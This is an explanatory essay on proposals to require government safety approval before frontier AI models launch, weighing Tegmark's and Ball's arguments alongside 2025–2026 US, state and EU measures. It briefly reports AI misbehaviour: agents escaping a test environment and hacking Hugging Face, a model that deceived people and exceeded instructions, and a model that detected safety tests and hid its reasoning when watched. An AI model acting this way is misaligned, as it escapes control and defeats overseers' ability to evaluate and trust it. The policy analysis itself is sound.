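# Should AI models need safety approval before launch, as drugs, restaurants and dangerous biology do?

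## The proposal and the rules that apply to AI models now

A proposed pre-launch approval rule would bar companies from releasing their most capable AI models until an independent authority had examined and approved them. Supporters usually compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before its maker may sell it, and "an FDA for AI" is the common shorthand. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a rule for general-purpose AI.

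Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, proposed an unusually limited form of safety approval in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 21 November 2025. His opponent, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They debated whether to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the whole human species, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Tegmark soon argued that a law need not define superintelligence. He said it could instead name the harms that society will not accept and require each company to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause them.

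Late in the debate he separated two questions that had been treated as one: whether there should be "any kind of safety standards", and what exactly they should require. He said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement". Before launching a model, a company would need to present "a good quantitative case" that the model will not bring down the US government. The proposal is light in that it has only one requirement, though that requirement might still be hard to meet.

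Ball expected standards to form gradually, over a decade or more, out of practical experience and court cases. But he opposed a body that has to give its approval before anyone may go ahead.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so today's frontier model will be an ordinary one in a year or two. A model's launch is its first release to users outside the company that built it. Developers can also use a model internally before launching it, or without ever launching it, and Tegmark's wording does not cover that use.

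An approval rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must supply evidence of safety before launching a product. Under liability law, which Ball described as the usual American way of handling a new technology, the injured party or the state must prove its case after the harm. A safety case, a term Tegmark borrowed from engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He said an aircraft maker must answer a high-level question from the regulator, such as how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails, but may choose its own alloys and suppliers.

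### Standards, permits, approvals and inspections

Both debaters drew on restaurants, medicines and aircraft, and their examples mix four kinds of rule.

A safety standard is a condition that a product or firm must meet, whoever checks it. US law sets a crash-test standard for children's car seats, for example, but manufacturers certify their own seats and don't need government approval before selling them. A permit allows a firm or site to operate, like the one a restaurant gets from the local health department before it opens. Approval applies to a single product, so a drug company that already sells fifty medicines still needs the FDA to approve the next one. Inspection after opening checks a business that is already operating, as when a health inspector visits a kitchen that has been serving for years.

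These differences matter for Tegmark's line that the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. A sandwich shop has to meet standards, hold a permit and allow inspections, but nobody approves the sandwiches themselves. The comparison therefore supports rules for AI companies better than it supports the decision on each model that Tegmark wants. His opening statement has a similar weakness. He listed cars with medicines and airplanes as products whose makers must first satisfy independent scientists, but US carmakers certify their own vehicles, as makers of child seats do. Medicines fit his description, and new aircraft designs largely do.

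### What binds a developer in December 2026

Tegmark also told Ball that no binding regulation prevented anyone from launching a model, which was correct for the United States in November 2025. Ball replied that a company can still be sued for releasing something dangerous, and that several chatbot makers already had been.

States have since passed binding rules, but Congress has not. California and New York have laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish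 a report on each new frontier model no later than launch and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Under SB 53, developers largely write their own safety standards. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. The state does not approve or reject models before launch, so a company whose framework and report meet the law's requirements can launch the same day.

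New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 its main duties do not yet apply. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the developer would have judged that risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December 2025 has no approval step either. It follows California's approach of published safety plans, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee the large developers.

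The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's access to the European market or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission needs a reason to intervene, whereas a drug cannot be sold until a regulator approves it.

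None of these laws requires approval before launch. Tegmark's sandwich comparison is still too broad, because large developers now have binding legal duties in California and will soon have them in New York. But it holds for permission: a sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens, while a company can launch a frontier model in the United States without a permit for itself or approval for the model.

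### Washington's plan to vet models

In the spring of 2026, the federal government came close to something like safety approval for AI models, at least judging by one official's remarks. The trigger came in April, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement unsettled an administration that had mostly resisted regulating AI.

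On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order to form a group of officials and industry executives to work out how the government could vet new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security offices would run the review. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the review would not necessarily block a model's release, so it would have been a test before launch but not an approval requirement.

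Two days later, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described it in stronger terms. He said officials were studying a process that would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

On 8 May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory. Ball is Tegmark's opponent. The idea also met resistance inside the White House. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, worried that even voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

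An early, unsigned draft of the order would have been mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The text that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was voluntary. It gave the government 90 days with a model before launch if the developer agreed, and it ruled out any reading that would allow compulsory licensing. Trump called off the ceremony that day, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. Görgen (2026) objected in an opinion piece, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, that the leaked draft did not support this description, since companies could have declined to take part. This is a fair objection based on the text, but it does not address Sacks's fear about where a voluntary scheme might lead.

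Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Review was still voluntary, could now last up to 30 days, and applied only to models above a threshold that the NSA would set with a classified benchmark. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quoted the clause that denies any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

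On the day the president's order came out, OpenAI went further and called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that already tests models under voluntary agreements, would do the testing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the proposal to both real concern and self-interest, because large, well-funded firms can handle such reviews more easily than their rivals.

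Ten days later the government showed that it could take a model off the market without an approval system. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive and placed two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, three days after their launch. *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that the letter ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for all customers, including Americans. The US government had taken part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to the whole industry would in effect stop the leading developers from deploying anything new.

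The government also paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), which drew on a *Financial Times* report. Within weeks, officials had removed Anthropic's models after launch and held back OpenAI's before launch, though no statute set out a test that either company could have passed in advance. So although developers in the United States don't need approval to launch a model, the industry isn't simply unregulated, because the government can still hold back or remove one.

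The official position did not change. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, told the *Financial Times* on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He objected to a central agency that would require a company to hire "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. An internal team would check that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would assess them again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

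Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explained that it has no legal force, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. Kumari's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The external audit is the nearest thing in the document to Tegmark's independent experts, but the auditor examines the company's controls and has no power to hold back a model. The companies did, however, agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

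Congress has not yet done so. Several bills and drafts were circulating by early December, with no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state rules such as California's and New York's.

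## The case for approval before launch

Most supporters of pre-launch approval argue from equal treatment. Society makes the producers of some dangerous goods prove safety before sale, they reason, so it should ask the same of AI companies. Much of the wording comes from Max Tegmark, in the debate that Shapira hosted, and from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In full, the argument runs:

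1. Makers of powerful products must prove them safe before selling them. Tegmark told Dean Ball that a company selling medicines or airplanes has to satisfy "independent scientists who don't have a conflict of interest".
2. Frontier models are at least as dangerous as those products. Tegmark described superintelligence as "vastly more powerful in terms of the downside than hydrogen bombs".
3. Nothing about AI justifies an exemption. Tegmark called his scheme "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech".
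4. Developers should therefore have to prove a frontier model safe before launch. Approval like the FDA's "seems like the very least we should have for AI", Hinton said on a podcast in October 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

The premise about powerful products is too broad, since cars and operating systems go on sale without approval. It holds better for products that can do grave, irreversible harm. Ball accepts much of this narrower claim. He wants deep reform of the FDA but did not call for abolishing it, and he agreed that lawsuits alone are a poor answer to rare and enormous losses.

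The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about danger, because it fails if frontier models do not belong in that smaller group. The two debaters disagree widely about that premise. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at roughly 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance that humans lose control at over 90 per cent if companies may legally launch superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later. They were estimating different events under different conditions, but that hardly explains a roughly 9,000-fold difference.

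Tegmark's evidence also does not fully support the premise, because the premise is about frontier models and his warnings are about superintelligence, which he thought no company was likely to build in 2025. A supporter can reply that nobody knows in advance which frontier model will be the first dangerous one. The FDA reviews every new drug for a similar reason, although many would turn out to be harmless. To make this argument, supporters must show that some coming models could be catastrophic and that developers cannot reliably identify them on their own, but they need not defend a figure of 90 per cent.

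Events in 2026 have made the case for approval before launch easier to argue. Hinton pointed to the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said such things "used to be the domain of science fiction", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. The incident was a loss of control, meaning that a model acted against its operators' wishes and they did not stop it in time, but it was far from a threat to a government. It happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented it.

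Ball disputes the premise about exemptions too. He regards AI models as general-purpose technology, like computers, and thinks no regulator could sensibly judge everything they do. He also suspected that the leading companies would never release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. That view gained some support in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model after tests found that it deceived people and exceeded its instructions. But a company can hold back a model only for dangers it has noticed. Tegmark had already made this point in the debate, saying that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known.

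### When one accident is too many

Tegmark agreed with Ball that learning from accidents had worked for cars. People bought them, some died, and governments gradually added seatbelt rules, traffic lights and speed limits. Fire codes and fire engines also came long after people began using fire.

But Tegmark argued that technology keeps growing more powerful, and that eventually a single mistake does more harm than society can bear. In his view, hydrogen bombs are already past that point. Supermarkets may not sell them, and he may not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory even if he promises to be careful.

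Lawsuits work badly in such cases, partly because the defendant cannot pay. Ball himself gave the example of someone using a model to cause a pandemic. If the damage came to $100 trillion, the claims would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the loss uncompensated. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less than it should, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Tegmark raised the worst case: "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability would not help then, though he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

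Hinton makes the same point about takeover: "you don't get a second chance". He compares the risk to a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which nobody would board. The comparison explains why a modest probability can justify precautions, but it isn't evidence that the probability for AI is near 10 per cent.

This is the strongest of the supporting arguments, because Ball grants its central step. It supports reviewing models for catastrophic risks, but gives little reason to review everything else a model might do. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a court can assess the damage and the company can usually pay. Tegmark accepts this, and would leave self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to ordinary liability.

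The hydrogen bomb is also an awkward comparison because the US government forbids private citizens to have one, rather than examining privately built bombs and approving the safe ones. That makes the bomb a better precedent for banning some AI systems than for approving others.

Whether a company can undo a launch depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and run its trained parameters. The argument from irreversible harm therefore applies to an open-weight model if someone could discover a serious danger only after people have downloaded it. For a model on the company's servers, the disaster would have to happen before anyone reacted, or the model would have to be able to resist shutdown.

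### Naming the harm

Ball first objected in the debate that a ban on superintelligence needs a legal definition, and that any workable definition would cover systems people want. He imagined a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences and beats every human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

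Tegmark's plan would instead name forbidden harms. This model could launch if its developer made a convincing case that it would not cause any of them, for example by teaching terrorists to make biological weapons. This is a good answer to the complaint about defining superintelligence, because no official would have to decide whether a model is smarter than people.

The law must still define which models need a safety case. Tegmark suggested any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", but companies would have to guess which experts count. California's threshold is much clearer, but it measures how much computing went into a model, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

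Tegmark's drug example is also hard to reconcile with his single requirement. He said it would be foolish for the FDA to ban only the birth defects that thalidomide caused, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Drug companies have to look for and measure every kind of side effect. By the same reasoning, a rule about overthrowing the government would miss a model that helps someone start an epidemic. The example supports a wide search for harms, and the single requirement makes sense only as a first step towards one.

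### Making safety research pay

Supporters also expect an approval rule to lead companies to spend more on safety research. At present, a developer that delays a model to study its dangers may lose customers to a rival that does not. Under an approval rule, neither company could sell its model without safety evidence, so how soon each could start selling would depend on the researchers who produce that evidence. Tegmark said that drug companies respect their safety researchers because they help the companies beat competitors to market. According to ZME Science, Hinton said that "the invisible hand is not going to keep us safe" and that only government regulation can force large companies to do more safety research.

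Tegmark supported the argument by comparing budgets. He said that the leading AI companies spend "maybe 1%" on safety, and that Novartis, Pfizer and Moderna spend far more on clinical trials and safety.

The figure for AI companies is a rough guess. Tegmark gave no source for it and did not say whether he meant a share of revenue, research costs or total spending. The companies do not publish a comparable number, and one would depend on what they counted as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

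Drug companies publish their research costs, but these cover much more than safety. Pfizer spent about $10.8 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 17 per cent of its revenue. That total includes the search for new compounds and trials of whether they work. Hinton's estimate that it takes about $1 billion of work to convince the FDA also covers more than safety. Drug companies very probably devote a larger share of their money to legally required testing than AI companies do, but neither man has shown how much of the difference is spending on safety.

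The incentive might also be weaker for AI than for medicines. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it isn't allowed to sell, whereas an AI developer can use an unapproved model internally to write software and speed up research. Companies would invest in whatever evidence the authority accepts, so they would become good at passing weak tests if those were enough for approval, and would have little reason to produce evidence if none could satisfy the authority.

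Companies sometimes put safety first without such a rule. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had slowed some of its most advanced projects to strengthen safety and security, and called the change "a very painful retooling". But he spoke two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so this looks like a company learning from an accident, a method Tegmark considers too dangerous for the most powerful systems.

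### How the idea developed

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, made the comparison with the FDA years before ChatGPT. Tutt argued that courts would struggle with harms from algorithms whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. He proposed a specialist federal agency that would set standards for most algorithms and require the most dangerous to be approved before sale.

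At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies release a model widely. He also asked for an agency that could recall products afterwards. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government license the most capable models.

Two research institutes then looked at how the FDA's methods might apply to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safe before sale* (2023), recommended checkpoints throughout a model's life, with the burden of proof on the developer. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), was more cautious and did not think governments could simply copy the agency. It emphasized the FDA's power to make companies produce information they would otherwise never collect. This is a separate reason to require approval,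 because the public may learn more about what companies sell even if regulators reject nothing.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the leading AI developer Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI like the industry-funded one that polices Wall Street brokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

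On the October podcast, Hinton asked for something like drug approval. Within a few weeks he proposed a specific test in a Guardian interview, which Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* says was published on 3 November. Before release, a company would have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that its model "does more good than harm", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

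He also supports a plan that Finland and 32 other countries have approved, according to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*. It would require tests of frontier models, with independent evaluators and common standards. Compulsory testing is a step towards approval, but it amounts to approval only if models that fail can't be released.

### From one requirement to a new federal department

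People who want "an FDA for AI" can want quite different things. The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets an even higher standard of proof.

| Proposal | What someone must show | What happens until then |
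|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's single requirement | A good quantitative case that the model will not overthrow the US government | The developer may not launch that model |
| Hassabis's standards body | A pass in tests for dangerous capabilities, including cyber and biological ones | Nothing while testing is voluntary; later, no deployment in the United States |
| Hinton's test | Statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm | The developer may not release that model |
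| Sanders-Casar bill | Whatever the rules of a new federal department demand | Advanced development stops until the rules exist; superintelligence stays illegal |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Nobody may develop superintelligence |

Hinton's test covers more than Tegmark's requirement because it counts every kind of harm and every benefit, but it is not always stricter. Suppose a model could lead to cures for several major diseases but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of helping to bring down the government. An authority that weighs good against harm might approve it, while one that tolerates a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would reject it whatever the benefits. A model that poses no danger to the government but is useful mainly for fraud would meet Tegmark's requirement and fail Hinton's test. Tegmark has praised experts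 who weigh benefits and harms as the FDA does, so the single requirement is probably the minimum he would accept at the start, not his ideal.

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command. The bill could therefore cover accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face, which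 a rule that applied only at launch would miss.

The bill's definition of superintelligence shows why Tegmark preferred to avoid defining it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Read literally, that could include models already on sale. Their later announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition, an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". That would still cover the helpful AI mathematician and lawyer that Ball described.

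Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government. Under the sponsors' definition, no safeguard would make such a system legal. Under Tegmark's similar requirement, by contrast, a developer could admit that a model has dangerous abilities and still win approval with good evidence that it will stay under control.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on the whole field of superintelligence development until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". No single company could meet those conditions by submitting evidence about its own model. The second condition depends on public support rather than evidence, and the public might reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

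Tegmark said the statement was vague on purpose. He compared it to early demands for a law against child pornography, when people broadly agreed on the need for a ban before experts settled the exact definitions. In his account, the statement builds political will, and a law setting safety standards like the FDA's would follow. But the two are not quite consistent, because the statement would ban developing superintelligence, while the standards would apply only when a company wants to launch a model it has already built.

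## The case against approving models

Some opponents of pre-launch approval accept that AI could be dangerous. In his debate with Max Tegmark, Dean Ball accepted that models might help people carry out catastrophic biological and cyber attacks, and he wanted governments to prepare for both. But he objected to an authority that decides, model by model, what may launch. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, so an approval rule would now bind his employer.

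### Regulating uses instead of models

Tegmark brought up the sandwich shop to show how little US law requires of AI companies. Ball used the same example to argue that the law should regulate the uses of a language model rather than the model itself. A restaurant probably has many computers, he said, and some of them help get the ham and bread to the kitchen. Health inspectors check the restaurant because that is where bad food makes people ill. Nobody regulates the computers for their part in delivering ham, since they also do many other jobs. Many of the fields that use AI already have regulators who can judge a particular use.

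For harms that no existing regulator covers, Ball looked for a physical step that a criminal can't avoid. His example was made-to-order DNA. A model might help a terrorist design a virus, but someone still has to make the genetic material. If the law requires the manufacturer to screen each order for signs of a pathogen, the manufacturer can refuse the dangerous ones. This check works equally well whether the customer used ChatGPT, a downloaded open-weight model or a textbook. Ball worked on such policies in the White House.

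Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen defences before everyone has it.

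Opponents of approval cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. When worms began spreading across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at issuing patches. Programs that find vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

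These measures would be useful under any system of AI regulation, but they don't cover every danger. Controls on laboratory suppliers wouldn't stop a model from breaking into a computer network. In the Hugging Face incident there was no outside user to regulate, because the agents were OpenAI's own. DNA screening that relies on a list of known pathogens could also miss a newly invented one, so the manufacturer would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Ball mentioned models, trained on genetic sequences, that can simulate how a virus might evolve to become more virulent.

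Resilience also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for the legislation, funding and coordination that their plan needs, and that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites for a while. They also start from a forecast of the median outcome, set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, whereas a rule against catastrophe is meant for outcomes far from the median.

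They regard an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what other people do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Tegmark's single requirement clearly restricts people before harm has happened. It would burden companies for what other people do only where a person used the model to attack the government. If the model acted on its own, the burden would fall on the company that built it. The requirement would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it.

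By June 2026, Ball wanted controls on AI models as well as on their use. His essay *What Should Be Done* called for rigorous safeguards on models, DNA screening and better surveillance for outbreaks. He still opposed approving each model, even though he did not think rules on use would be enough.

### Standards written too early

Ball objects that officials setting early standards would be guessing. He told Tegmark that rules written in a "regulator's conference room", before anyone has practical experience, tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. Those rules are then hard to change, because companies and officials build their work around them. He gave the example of drug trials, which measure average results across large groups and suit personalized treatments badly. He made the same argument when he said "regulation invites path dependency" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation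 that runs a podcast on AI risk.

An AI model is hard to define as a product, and *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, lists this among the ways drug-style approval fits frontier models badly. A drug's formula stays the same from year to year, but Ball expects that some future models will keep learning after launch, so their parameters could change every day and differ for each user. A regulator would then have to decide whether a changed model was still the product it had approved.

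Critics also object that approval would delay models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after Kevin Hassett's remark about proving models safe, contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. It argues that delaying a model holds up medical research, cybersecurity and productivity. But the comparison exaggerates how long approval takes, because the figure for drugs runs from discovery to registration and so includes years of laboratory work that companies would do without any regulator. Ball argues more carefully that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after launch, before rivals catch up, so even a wait of several weeks is expensive.

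Ball found an example of learning by use in 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that many users found far too strict. He thought that caution was probably sensible at launch, and that Anthropic could have safely loosened the safeguards as it saw how people used the model. The government's order ended that process within days. Ball also warned in June that a federal safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

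Tegmark doubted that there was time to learn this way. He pointed out that Sam Altman had spoken of superintelligence within about a thousand days, so it might arrive before Ball's decade of gradual standard-setting was over. "Maybe. Yes," Ball said. This is a serious weakness in Ball's plan if the first bad accident could prevent any later correction.

The single requirement also avoids some of the guesswork, because it sets an outcome and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Ball doubted that this freedom lasts in practice, since regulators' guidelines push companies towards some designs and away from others. The authority would also have to decide what evidence counts as a good case, and early assumptions could become fixed in those decisions instead.

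### What courts can and cannot do

Ball thinks that a company should be free to release new technology unless it acts with "reckless disregard or gross negligence". He would leave the rest to lawsuits. A large test of that approach began in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, and it cites the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. The case supports Ball's claim that AI companies are already subject to the law. But California sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

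The economist Steven Shavell explained when lawsuits are enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability with safety rules on four points:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters too little when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
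- **Chance of being sued.** It also deters too little when victims can't trace the harm to the company, or when the evidence disappears.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while a regulator checks everyone.

Ball's arguments about knowledge and cost are good ones for ordinary harms from AI. He complained in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience with frontier AI. The other two points matter more for a catastrophe, as his own example of a $100 trillion pandemic shows.

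Suppose the developer in that example has assets of $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut the risk of the pandemic by 1 in 10,000. The measure would prevent an average of $10 billion in damage to society. The company can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the measure would save it at most $100 million in expected damages. A company that thinks only about lawsuits would refuse to spend $200 million on it.

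Suing the attacker would not help either. Ball mocked the idea to 80,000 Hours, saying that the terrorist is liable for the pandemic and "I look forward to suing them". Yet he has also proposed protecting developers from some claims over what other people do with their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of that plan, notes that developers would still be liable for a loss of control and for harm from their own use of a model. In his June essay, Ball suggested legal protection as a reward for companies that pass outside audits. Preventing misuse would then depend less on courts and more on auditors.

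### Whether a company would launch it anyway

Some events in 2026 support Ball's suspicion that developers would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that exceeded its instructions in tests. No law required either company to do so. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*.

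Promises have proved less reliable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It restricted Mythos Preview two months later, so a company without a pledge may still show restraint. But under the new policy, whether Anthropic pauses can depend on how close its competitors are. OpenAI's safety rules have had a similar exception since 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

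Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators but offered them only some of the internal resources its researchers use. The blogger TheZvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the promise.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, shows how a company might fail to notice a danger. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, about half the time, the model could tell safety testers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

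Ball's prediction depends on the danger being visible, and he has since cast doubt on that. In September he wrote that human experts either cannot or soon will not be able to give robust assurances that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). Tegmark worried instead that companies would knowingly accept too much risk. He noted that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the risk from AI at 15 to 25 per cent and was still building it.

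### Who gains power from licensing

Ball's worst fear for AI is tyranny. He described to Tegmark a society in which a small group controls the most powerful technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and most people have little say over their lives. He thought licensing would make such a society "substantially likelier". A law that lets only approved groups work on advanced AI gives them a monopoly. Established industries could also use the regulator to block models that threaten their business.

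After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, Ball complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the officials who gave it. He expected only organisations that were already powerful, including the federal government, to get the best models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked.

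Yet the government did this without an approval law. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have limited what officials could do to Anthropic. Ball partly agrees, and compared AI companies to the crypto industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable government action.

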